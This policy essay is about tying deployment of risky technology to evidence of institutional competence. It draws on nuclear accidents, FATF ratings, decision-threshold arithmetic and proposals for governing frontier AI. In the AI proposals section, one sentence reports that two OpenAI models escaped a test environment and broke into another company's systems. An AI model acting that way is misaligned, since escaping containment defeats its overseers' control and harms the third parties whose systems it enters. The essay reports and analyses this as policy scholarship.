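# Institutional Competence as a Condition for Deploying Risky Technology: Which Evidence Should Count

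## What it means to make deployment depend on institutional competence

Governments usually decide whether to admit a hazardous technology by examining the technology itself, such as whether a reactor design is sound or what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. A competence condition adds a requirement about whoever will be in charge of the technology. It permits deployment only if there is specified evidence of institutional competence, which means the ability of an organisation, regulator or state to keep a given hazard under control in practice, including when things go wrong. The case for such a rule starts from the observation that two operators with the same reactor or AI model may get different outcomes, depending on whether each can notice its own mistakes and correct them in time.

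Two American nuclear plants came close to providing this comparison in the late 1970s. Davis-Besse in Ohio and Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania both had reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox. In September 1977, a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open and cooling water began to escape. The fault came from a relay missing from the valve's control circuit, according to a file at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The crew closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, and nothing serious followed. In March 1979, a relief valve also stuck open at Three Mile Island. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, a control-room light there showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators thought it meant the valve had shut. The leak ran for more than two hours, and the reactor core was severely damaged.

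The Davis-Besse crew also interfered with the emergency cooling pumps, misled by a rising water level in the tank that controls the reactor's pressure. At Three Mile Island, the same misreading led operators to cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100. The commission concluded that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators there had left the pumps alone. The Davis-Besse crew did find the leak much faster, but luck accounts for part of the difference in damage, because their plant was running at only 9 percent of full power.

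The difference was not mainly one of individual skill either. Derivan, who was shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, makes this point in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The commission also found the training at Three Mile Island deficient. It found that an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, an NRC official, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had each seen the danger beforehand. Nobody passed a warning on to the utilities. For more than a year, knowledge that could have prevented the accident existed within the industry but did not reach the control room. Getting such knowledge to the staff who need it is a large part of institutional competence.

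### How a competence condition differs from its neighbours

A capability threshold is a rule that takes effect when a technology can do some specified thing, for example when an AI model scores above a set mark on a test of dangerous abilities. Two operators of the same model fall on the same side of the threshold, however different they are. A government could combine the threshold with a competence requirement, for example by leaving models below the threshold alone and demanding evidence of competence from anyone who wants to run a model above it.

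A safety test of a product does not assess its operator. NRC's *Design certification* describes a 40-year approval of a standard reactor design, granted without reference to any site or application to run a plant. Evidence about the design applies wherever it is built. In October 2026 the NRC issued a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences draw on earlier authorisations of a demonstration reactor by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Evidence of competence does not transfer this way, because one company's good record is little guide to the competence of the next company to buy the reactor.

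American law requires separate findings about the plant and the applicant for a reactor operating licence. Under *Issuance of operating license*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find that the plant conforms to its permit and can run without endangering the public. It must also find that the applicant is "technically and financially qualified", although electric utilities are exempt from the financial requirement.

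Engineers often assess only the product. The US Department of Defense and other agencies, for example, use technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that runs from basic principles to a system with a record in real operation. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) argue that this scale leaves out too much for military AI, and they propose adding the readiness of the human users and the organisation's oversight of the system. In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) offer a framework for assessing both the model and the institution that receives it in the public sector.

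A competence condition differs from general trust in an institution. People may trust a ministry or a company because of its reputation or its record in other work, but neither necessarily bears on the hazard in question. An electricity company can run coal plants well for decades and still be unready to run a nuclear reactor. A competence condition specifies the hazard and, in advance, the evidence that will count, so an applicant with an excellent reputation can still fail.

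### Whose competence: operator, regulator, state and arrangements between states

Institutional competence can be assessed at four levels. The first is the operator, such as a utility, an airline or an AI developer, which runs the technology from day to day. The second is the regulator, which licenses and inspects the operator. The third is the state. State capacity is its ability to carry out its decisions, such as raising taxes, keeping order and administering rules. The fourth is arrangements between states, such as treaties, common standards and peer reviews. Strength at one level does not imply strength at another, and much of the evidence for this comes from Japan's nuclear industry in March 2011.

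When a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and then a tsunami struck Japan's northeast coast, three reactors melted down at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant. The Tohoku Electric Power Company's Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre and had reactors of the same type and vintage, but it shut down safely. *10 years after Fukushima, safety is still nuclear power's greatest challenge* (Kurokawa and Meshkati, 2021) credits Tohoku's safety culture, meaning habits and attitudes that give safety priority over other aims. Both companies answered to the same weak regulator, so on this account an operator can be competent even when its regulator is not.

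The engineering record supports a more cautious version of the story. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) attributes Onagawa's escape to good design for earthquakes and tsunamis. The main part of the site stood at 14.8 metres, above a wave of about 13 metres, and one of five outside power lines survived. The ground around the worst-hit units at Fukushima Daiichi stood at 10 metres, and the wave there was also about 13 metres, although Kurokawa and Meshkati say Onagawa faced the larger wave. Still, a company chooses the height of its site, and TEPCO had reason to reconsider its choice because its trial calculations in 2008 gave possible flood heights of 13.7 to 15.7 metres at Daiichi.

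TEPCO also owned a third plant, Fukushima Daini, which makes it hard to sort the companies into one good and one bad. Workers there replaced damaged pump motors, laid nearly 9 kilometres of temporary cable and brought all four reactors to a safe shutdown, which The Japan Times' *Culture of safety can make or break nuclear power plants* (2014) calls "epic improvisation". They also had a surviving outside power line and less severe flooding. One company can evidently perform very differently at two sites 12 kilometres apart, which is a problem for any rule that assesses each company as a whole.

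A good regulator does not guarantee a good operator either. Through its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews how other countries oversee their airlines. The review covers a country's ability to meet international standards and expressly excludes the ability of individual carriers. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a country fails if it lacks the necessary laws, or if its aviation authority lacks technical expertise, trained staff or adequate guidance for inspectors.

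A capable state does not always produce a capable regulator, either. In 2011 Japan could tax, build and administer about as well as any country. Yet the parliamentary commission that Kurokawa chaired found that the country's nuclear regulators had let operators "apply regulations on a voluntary basis". This was a clear case of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the agency that oversees it. International arrangements had not made up for this. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) judged that TEPCO and the regulator might have foreseen the danger from a massive tsunami if they had followed international best practices and standards.

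### Four kinds of evidence

Laws, budgets, staff numbers and written plans are the easiest evidence to collect. An institution can hardly function without them, but it can have them all and still do very little. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, therefore gives countries separate ratings for technical compliance, which is having the required laws and bodies, and effectiveness, which is getting the results they exist to produce. FATF (2022) states that the effectiveness assessment "differs fundamentally" from the assessment of technical compliance. Under FATF's current *5th Round Methodology*, assessors check 40 recommendations for technical compliance and 11 outcomes for effectiveness.

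The two ratings can differ widely. ACAMS's *FATF gives Belgium mixed review* (2025) reports that Belgium complied fully or largely with 33 of the 40 recommendations but earned only "moderate", the second-lowest score, on nine of the 11 outcomes. Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says* describes a similar gap across countries, with 52 percent having the laws needed to identify the real owners of companies but only 9 percent meeting the matching standard for effectiveness. The effectiveness ratings reflect results more closely than a list of statutes does, but they are judgements by experts from other member countries, not a direct measure of crime prevented.

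Inspections, audits and logs can show whether staff follow procedures. They let an assessor see daily practice more closely, but the quality of the procedures limits the value of this evidence. At Three Mile Island, the emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that the leak would continue until someone closed the backup valve. An auditor could have confirmed that the crew followed this procedure perfectly without learning whether they could stop a leak.

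Performance under test means drills, simulated emergencies and other exercises. Their great advantage is that an institution can face an event it has never met in reality, but somebody has to think of the event first. Before 1979 the NRC's licensing reviews concentrated on large breaks in a reactor's cooling system, and the accident that year involved a small break. An exercise designed by the same people would probably have had the same gap.

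Results from real operation include accidents, near misses and the handling of actual emergencies. They are closest to what a decision-maker wants to know, but they arrive late, and for rare disasters there are few of them. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island noted that, given the probabilities in an earlier federal study, an accident of that kind was to be expected within the roughly 400 reactor-years American plants had accumulated by then. A company with two reactors would need 200 years to accumulate as much experience, so ten years without an accident would be weak evidence that it could handle one.

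Public health authorities already collect several of these kinds of evidence together. The International Health Regulations, a treaty on the spread of disease, require states to maintain minimum capacities for detecting and responding to outbreaks. WHO's *IHR Monitoring and Evaluation Framework* combines annual self-assessment, evaluation with outside experts, simulation exercises and reviews of how a country handled real events. The self-assessment is compulsory but the outside evaluation is voluntary, as Razavi, Collins and colleagues point out, and it is meant to happen only every four to five years. Who gathers the evidence matters as well as what kind it is, because a government has an obvious reason to grade its own laboratories generously, as a company would have when grading its own drills.

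### Indicators and the two ways of being wrong

Nobody can observe competence directly, so every assessment relies on indicators. These are observable facts used as evidence of competence, such as the number of trained inspectors, a score in an exercise or the minutes a crew takes to find a leak. An indicator's predictive validity is how well it forecasts later performance when measured beforehand. Kurokawa and Meshkati already knew that Tohoku's plant had survived when they described its safety culture as strong. To learn whether safety culture predicts performance, somebody would have had to rate both companies before 2011 and then compare the ratings with what happened, preferably at many more than two or three plants.

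A rule based on imperfect indicators will sometimes approve an incompetent institution (a false pass) and sometimes reject a competent one (a false refusal). If the parliamentary commission was right about TEPCO, allowing the company to run Fukushima Daiichi was a false pass. False refusals are much harder to detect, because an applicant that never operates cannot show that the refusal was wrong. Raising the threshold on the same indicator reduces false passes but increases false refusals, and reducing both requires a better indicator. How high to set the threshold depends on the harm an accident would do and the harm delay would do.

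### Binding conditions, advisory reviews and moratoria

The same evidence can carry very different legal weight. Under a binding condition, such as the American licence rule, the authority may not permit deployment until it has made the required finding. How much protection that rule gives depends on what the NRC accepts as proof that an applicant is qualified. A newer parallel rule, eCFR's *Issuance of operating licenses*, repeats the requirement. US reactor licensing is changing quickly, though. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes a 553-page proposal to rewrite much of it.

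An advisory review produces an opinion that the authority can set aside. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent expert panel established by Congress, gives the NRC this kind of advice. Under the newer licence rule, the NRC decides after it receives the committee's report, so the advice informs a binding decision but does not control it. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that a rule announced in November 2026 focuses the committee's reviews on novel and safety-significant issues, partly to meet tighter licensing deadlines. Good advice can also fail to lead to action. The committee received the Tennessee Valley Authority engineer's analysis of the fault behind Three Mile Island before the accident, but no warning reached the utilities.

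A moratorium stops deployment by everyone until its exit condition is met. That condition may itself be about competence. For instance, a government could suspend a technology until a regulator with trained inspectors is in place. Unlike a binding condition, which sorts applicants one at a time, a moratorium also holds back an operator that is ready today, so whoever imposes it accepts some false refusals from the start. If the exit condition requires only "adequate governance", without naming the institution that must improve or the evidence that would show it, people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether the moratorium should end.

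## The argument for waiting until institutions are competent

The argument for waiting has four premises:

- The harm a technology does depends on the institution that handles it as well as on the technology.
- Institutional competence can lag behind technical power.
- Waiting for competence to catch up costs less than deploying too early.
- An observer can recognise competence in advance well enough to act on it.

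If all four premises hold for a given hazard, it makes sense to delay the technology until the evidence of competence is good enough. But each premise faces a serious objection, and whether it holds may depend on the technology.

### Harm depends on who runs the technology

The best support for the first premise comes from comparing similar equipment run by different organisations, as at Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi, although site height and luck complicate that case. NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (2011) summarises a much larger comparison. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram studied 40 years of data on American reactors and linked the industry's deregulation and consolidation to a 10-percentage-point rise in operating efficiency. The rise was similar across reactor types, manufacturers and vintages, which suggests that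 it came from how companies ran the reactors. However, a company could improve efficiency at the expense of safety.

One objection is that some technologies may be beyond any institution's control. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, raised this possibility in MIRI's *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence* (2014). He compared controlling a system cleverer than ourselves to chimpanzees trying to get humans to do what the chimpanzees want. If that is right, the operator's competence hardly matters.

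Defenders of waiting can reply that competence is always relative to a hazard. Muehlhauser split the question into how hard the control problem is and whether civilisation will be competent enough to handle it. If nobody could control a technology, no institution would meet a competence condition until technical research made the problem easier. Who operates a technology matters most when only a careful institution can manage its hazards.

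### Competence can lag behind technical power

Muehlhauser's essay is mainly about the second premise. He describes a meeting where someone proposed that countries copy each other's best practices, such as opt-out organ donation, under which everyone is a donor after death unless they decline. The others found the idea boring because it was obviously good, and they agreed that it would never happen. Muehlhauser doubted that a civilisation like this could handle self-improving artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that could do most human jobs and make itself more capable. He compared the situation to putting a two-year-old in the driver's seat of a backhoe.

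Recent evidence weakens the use of organ donation as an example of institutional incompetence. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. After the switch, deceased donors rose by 1.21 per million people, a change too small to distinguish from chance, while living donors fell by 4.59 per million, or 29 percent. In follow-up surveys and experiments, people were less willing to donate while alive when they believed that the opt-out rule had already secured enough organs. Much of the earlier enthusiasm for opt-out came from registration rates, which were six times higher in opt-out countries, but not every registration leads to a transplant. Some other studies find benefits, and *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* calls the evidence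 mixed. Failure to adopt opt-out is evidence of incompetence only if opt-out is a good policy, and governments that hesitated may have had good reasons.

Organ donation was only part of Muehlhauser's case, and he conceded that the question of civilisational competence was unsettled. He thought settling it would take at least a book. He named two cases that suggest competence: humanity had avoided all-out nuclear war, and it had dealt with CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He also asked whether jumps in capability tend to force jumps in competence. He purposely did not specify what was inadequate about our civilisation. That is reasonable in an essay, but a regulator could not use such a judgement, because an applicant would not know what to fix. He also did not propose waiting. He expected that people would not resist building AGI for long, and concluded that they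 should start work on surviving it earlier and spend more on that work.

Muehlhauser also quotes a passage from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb. A child alone with a bomb should put it down and find an adult, but in Bostrom's analogy there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and no adult. The lack of an adult is a problem for any competence condition, because the judge of whether an institution is ready is another institution with its own weaknesses. The problem is worse when a whole civilisation is being judged, since it has no equivalent of the outside regulator that licenses a company.

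The strongest objection to this premise is that technologies spread slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They note that the productivity gains from electricity took nearly 40 years to appear after the first central power station, largely because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods. They expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly.

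Narayanan and Kapoor themselves limit the argument in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, noting that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Slow diffusion gives a hospital time to learn how to use a diagnostic system, but it does much less to protect the hospital from a criminal who attacks its computers with the same technology.

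Besides waiting, another way to close the gap is differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002. It involves slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, a government might fund vaccines and disease sensors while trying to delay biological weapons. This approach has technologies arrive in a safer order, whereas a competence condition requires institutions to be competent before a technology is deployed.

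*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) shows that it is often hard to classify technologies as dangerous or protective. A missile shield looks defensive, but it could make its owner more willing to strike first. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, among the technologies worth having early because it could help with other risks. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way today. He also observes that a nuclear force built for retaliation may be mainly offensive or mainly defensive, depending on its owner's institutions and military doctrine. So sorting technologies does not remove the need to assess institutions, and may even require it.

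### Waiting costs less than deploying too early

Waiting has a clear advantage when deployment is hard to reverse. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology whose scale can increase but not decrease. In their model, holding back now preserves the option of stopping later if bad news arrives. They add that going slowly allows time to build institutions and legal rules. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare.

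Whether deploying is better than waiting depends on the stakes. Let G be the gain from deploying if the institution is competent and L the loss if it is not, both measured against waiting. If p is the probability that the institution is competent, deploying is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(G + L). When the possible loss is 19 times the possible gain, the institution has to be more than 95 percent likely to be competent for deploying to be better than waiting.

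Medicine has long used the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* describes the original version by Pauker and Kassirer, in which the threshold is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the harm of treating one who does not. This is the same as L/(G + L), with B as G and H as L. If the benefit is nine times the harm, a doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes 10 percent.

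Djulbegovic and colleagues also gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, descriptions of patients who might have a lung clot or a relapse of leukaemia. Fewer chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell, as the rule predicts. But a model that combined the calculated threshold with intuition and anticipated regret fitted their answers best. Regulators may well feel regret too, and they are likely to regret false passes more because false refusals are hard to detect. A regulator may therefore demand more certainty than the stakes justify.

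The main objection to waiting is that people will die in the meantime whom the technology might have saved. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that advanced AI might cure. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it if they survive the launch. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

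Under the same rule, a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40 require a probability of success of only about 3 percent. People who agree completely about how to decide can set thresholds as different as 3 percent and 95 percent because they disagree about what is at stake.

Two choices make Bostrom's threshold so low. First, he counts only people alive today, which Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls very uncharacteristic of him. Bostrom says he leaves future generations for later work, and he cites his 2003 finding that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk to humanity's survival. Second, his simple model compares launching now with never launching, while a competence condition compares launching now with launching later. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting, many of his scenarios favour a pause of months or a few years once the system exists and researchers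 can study it directly.

The argument for waiting also depends on delay making the technology safer. In Bostrom's models, very slow safety progress is usually a reason to launch sooner, because delay then adds little protection while people go on dying. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) examines the same problem for an AI company that must keep its monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and can delay by at most 12 months before a rival might overtake it. In the main scenario, safety research has to cut the danger of the final model by a factor of about 57, which takes at least 17.2 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety. Full-speed development would take 18 months, so the company has 30 months including the permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can respect both limits.

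If the research is somewhat more productive than that minimum, the delay can be very valuable. In the scenario, a company that does safety research first and then resumes development at the original pace reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, while giving up 13 percent of the value of its services to customers over five years. These figures rest on judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Nobody has a comparable figure for how quickly a regulator learns during a delay, either. A government that stops a technology without hiring inspectors or running exercises gives up the technology's benefits during the delay and gets very little in return.

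Another risk of waiting is that less careful rivals may go ahead. Bostrom warns that a pause may push work underground or towards less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. The rule can account for this because it measures gains and losses against waiting. Suppose waiting carries an expected loss of 4 because a reckless rival would deploy in the meantime, and deploying first would prevent this. G rises from 1 to 5, L falls from 19 to 15, and the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.75. If the rival would deploy anyway, the loss occurs whether or not one waits, and the threshold stays at 0.95. Anyone who cites rivals as a reason not to wait therefore needs to show that deploying first would stop them or at least limit the damage.

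A restriction that some rivals evade can still be useful. Nielsen compares imperfect bans to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are worth having. The comparison fits some hazards better than others. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom accepted imperfect compliance with rules on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but argued that a single breach could be fatal with self-replicating machines.

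### Competence can be recognised in advance

The last premise is about evidence. Suppose 1,000 institutions apply to use a technology and half of them are competent. If 90 percent of the competent institutions and 20 percent of the incompetent ones pass an indicator, then 450 competent and 100 incompetent institutions pass. The probability that an institution that passes is competent is therefore 450/550, or about 0.82, which is up from 0.5 but still too low if the threshold is 0.95.

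| Evidence | Competent institutions left | Incompetent institutions left | Probability of competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 0.50 |
| One pass | 450 | 100 | 0.82 |
| Two passes, independent indicators | 405 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Two passes, second partly redundant | 405 | 50 | 0.89 |
| Two passes, second wholly redundant | 450 | 100 | 0.82 |
| One pass, indicator gamed | 450 | 300 | 0.60 |

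A second indicator with the same error rates raises the probability to 0.953, which is just enough, if the two indicators are independent. Independence here means that incompetent institutions that passed the first indicator are no more likely than other incompetent institutions to pass the second. Two audits that rely on the same documents are not independent, and if the second repeats the first, it adds nothing. If the second indicator is only partly redundant, so that half of the incompetent institutions that passed the first also pass the second, the probability reaches only 0.89, which is too low.

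Gaming weakens the evidence more. If incompetent institutions learn to satisfy an indicator without becoming competent, so that 60 percent of them pass, an institution that passes has only a 0.6 probability of being competent. Two independent passes on such indicators would raise that only to 0.69. The probability also depends on how many applicants were competent to begin with. If only a fifth were, passing both of the original, ungamed indicators would leave it at 0.84.

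Weak evidence can still be worth collecting. Bostrom models safety tests that cannot reliably tell a 10 percent risk of catastrophe from a 20 percent risk, but can usually identify a terrible system. Even these tests improve the outcome, because developers can launch early after repeated passes and hold back after failures. His tests examine the AI system, but the reasoning also applies to tests of the institution in charge. He adds that much of the tests' value depends on whether the results change what decision-makers do.

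A stronger objection is that nobody knows the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no sound basis, because there is no set of similar past events or precise model to calculate them from. They add that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Regulators may not be able to get better estimates from the people who know most. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, notes that scientists and companies often disagree with regulators about how far to develop a technology, and so have little reason to report their beliefs truthfully.

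This objection is right about precision, since saying that a company developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) is 95 percent likely to be competent would be a guess. The calculation is still useful for checking an argument. If someone says that one audit is enough, we can ask how often incompetent companies pass it and how bad an accident would have to be before one audit was no longer enough. Researchers can estimate the error rates from experience when there are many institutions and frequent outcomes, but they have much less evidence when the outcomes are rare disasters.

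A strict rule may also reject every applicant. Requiring both independent indicators in the example rejects 95 of the 500 competent applicants. If the possible loss is 99 times the gain, the threshold rises to 0.99, and even three independent passes fall slightly short at 0.989. Four would be enough, but 172 of the 500 competent applicants would fail at least one. For the worst catastrophes, then, a competence condition can amount to a ban. Bostrom lists a temporary pause becoming permanent among the ways a pause can go wrong. The rule can also block deployment if one party whose cooperation it requires refuses, as local officials did at the Shoreham nuclear plant in New York. Supporters of a competence condition can reduce this danger by checking that a good institution could realistically produce the evidence they require. If none could, they should openly defend the policy as a ban.

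A deeper reason why no institution might qualify is that institutions gain much of their competence by operating. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a lot of organisational knowledge is never written down. Safety limited how far developers of self-driving cars could expand each round of testing, so the cars needed more than two decades of gradually harder driving. If a company had been barred from every road until it was competent, it would never have learned enough to qualify.

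The usual answer is to let the institution start small. *Robust Technology Regulation* supports a tax on risky research combined with a fixed limit on experimentation, similar to the regulatory sandboxes that some governments use for financial products and AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo's later paper proposes an adaptive speed limit, which caps a technology's growth in each period and changes as evidence comes in. In their model, this limit gives the best guarantee against the worst case, whatever the company privately knows. It also allows for learning by waiting, which matters because some side effects appear only with time, however many people use the technology.

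Starting small works only if mistakes at that scale are survivable and people can learn something from them about larger ones. Many mistakes with self-driving cars would be survivable, since one crash does not destroy a city. Muehlhauser feared that AGI would be different, because people usually get things right by learning from dozens or hundreds of failures and may get only a few attempts at AGI.

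### Resilience as an alternative

In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for putting most of the effort into resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. When the internet let malicious programs spread around the world, defenders improved browsers and operating systems, paid people to report flaws and got better at installing fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. They argue that restricting the most capable AI models would gain a few months at most, because freely downloadable models are close behind, and that enforcing the restrictions would require ever more intrusive controls.

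Resilience lowers the decision threshold by making failure less harmful. If better defences cut the possible loss from 19 to 4, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.80, and the single pass, at 0.82, is now enough. A few months' delay could also help if defenders use the time well. This is the idea behind adaptation buffers, which are periods for preparing before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. Restriction and resilience can therefore work together, although they compete for money and political attention.

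Resilience needs competent institutions too, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. A government has to pass laws, provide funds, coordinate its agencies, build early-warning systems and get information quickly to schools, hospitals and power companies. They write that decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures have weakened the American state's ability to do this, and that its record on resilience so far is underwhelming. Relying on resilience lets a country require less of each AI developer but makes it depend more on its own government.

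## Proposals to tie AI deployment to governance capacity

Leading AI developers already publish rules for when they would hold a model back, mostly based on capability thresholds. In these safety frameworks, a company lists dangerous abilities, tests its models for them, and promises stronger safeguards or a halt once a model reaches a set level. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that OpenAI has pledged to pause development at its top level, "critical", until it can build better controls. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the threshold, but OpenAI, which wrote the rule and decides whether a model has triggered it, had not confirmed this when Nolan wrote.

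Other proposals assess the institutions around the model but differ on which ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large AI developers as businesses. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (August 2026), proposes that government examiners inspect those businesses. Legara and colleagues assess the public agency that will use an AI system. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, assess the whole country.

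| Proposal | Institution under assessment | Assessor | Evidence | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Large AI developers | A regulator, not specified | The company's procedures and activities | Left open |
| ARI | The few largest AI developers | Government examiners, perhaps with private help later | Model tests, inspections, incident reports, whistleblowers | Penalties or a halt |
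| Legara and colleagues | A public agency adopting a particular system | A mixed team with one outside reviewer | Approvals, data, staff, budget, legal basis | No deployment, or a pilot only |
| Gandhi and colleagues | A country | Developers, governments or other experts | Statistics, questionnaires, expert ratings | Tighter safeguards or different tests before release |

### Regulating the developer

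Ball and Ramakrishnan devote much of their argument to criticizing the usual way of deciding which AI work to regulate, which is to cover any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, set the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. The governor vetoed the bill in the same month that OpenAI released o1, a model that does better the longer it works on a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Companies could also dispute what counts as training, such as whether to include failed runs, and would have a reason to keep their models just under the threshold.

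They propose instead that regulation cover any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. The regulator could then examine activities that a model test would never reveal, such as how the company protects its secret algorithms or watches for employees who might sabotage a safety system.

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, spending determines only which companies the law covers, so a careful company and a careless one with the same budget would both be covered. The proposal identifies the right kind of institution for a competence condition but does not specify what a company would have to prove to meet it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task for now is to help the public and the government understand the risks. That is a reasonable place to start if nobody can yet say what a competent AI developer looks like, but a regulator that only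 gathers information cannot refuse a developer permission to deploy.

### Examining the developers and their examiners

ARI wants the government to make that judgement. In ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the group notes that California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, but says that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It sets six minimum conditions for a federal law:

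- Developers do not set the safety standards alone.
- The standards are mandatory, and a government authority sets and enforces them.
- Models must pass a substantive evaluation, with public results.
- Clear rules govern when the government can restrict or pause deployment.
- Independent examiners verify that developers meet the standards.
- Federal law overrides state law only narrowly, and only if it meets the other conditions.

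The third condition tests the product. The fifth comes closest to testing competence, because the examiners would also audit a company's general safety practices. Under ARI's full plan, one examination would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and another would check whether the framework meets the federal minimum. Three Mile Island showed that the second is essential, because a crew can follow a bad procedure perfectly. To collect the evidence, one government team would test the models and another would stay with each company, as the Federal Reserve's supervisors do with the largest banks. The testers may find that a model passed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while the inspectors at the company may find that it never ran the test.

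Developers would also report every quarter on how far they have automated their own research, including the share of AI-generated work that a person examined. A company could raise that share by having employees approve work they had barely read. ARI anticipates this by also asking whether supervisors can still assess the work properly, given its volume and speed.

If a company and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the company would have to stop until they settled the dispute. Senior officials could also order an emergency halt, which would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. Bad management alone would not meet that test, so officials would have to use the ordinary standards to identify a badly run company before an emergency arose.

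The plan's clearest competence condition applies to the examiners. ARI expects that the government may eventually have too few staff to examine every developer, so the plan would let accredited private firms take over some of the work. At first the government would do all the examinations. Later, each developer would be examined by the government and one private firm the developer chose, and finally by two private firms, one of them assigned by the government. Before private firms took over work in any area, the regulator would have to certify that the area had enough accredited capacity, using fixed criteria that ARI does not specify.

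The government itself would face no such test. It would start examining companies immediately, with dedicated funding and special hiring powers, because ARI thinks the likely constraint is volume, not competence. Ball and Ramakrishnan are less confident and refer to the government's "dearth of technical expertise".

### Assessing the user and the country

Legara and colleagues, who work at the Philippine education department's AI research centre, built their Institutional Alignment Readiness framework from two projects in a large, unnamed public school system. One project estimates children's body measurements from ordinary photographs so that schools can refer pupils who may need help. The team had collected data and begun developing a model within two months. Extending data collection to more schools took over six months longer because staff had to negotiate access at each site and fit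 the work into the school calendar. The other project analyses recordings of children reading aloud for early signs of learning difficulties. Before wider use, internal reviewers demanded limits on who could see a child's risk score, protection against stigmatising labels, and a way to refer children to qualified staff.

Neither project stalled because the model failed. Legara and colleagues asked what had been missing from the institution, and arrived at five dimensions of readiness:

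- Institutional and operational compatibility, such as a documented approval process and a training plan for staff.
- Data ecosystem maturity, such as data that represent the children the system will assess.
- Human oversight capacity, such as qualified reviewers with authority to override the system.
- Fiscal sustainability, such as a budget that lasts beyond the pilot.
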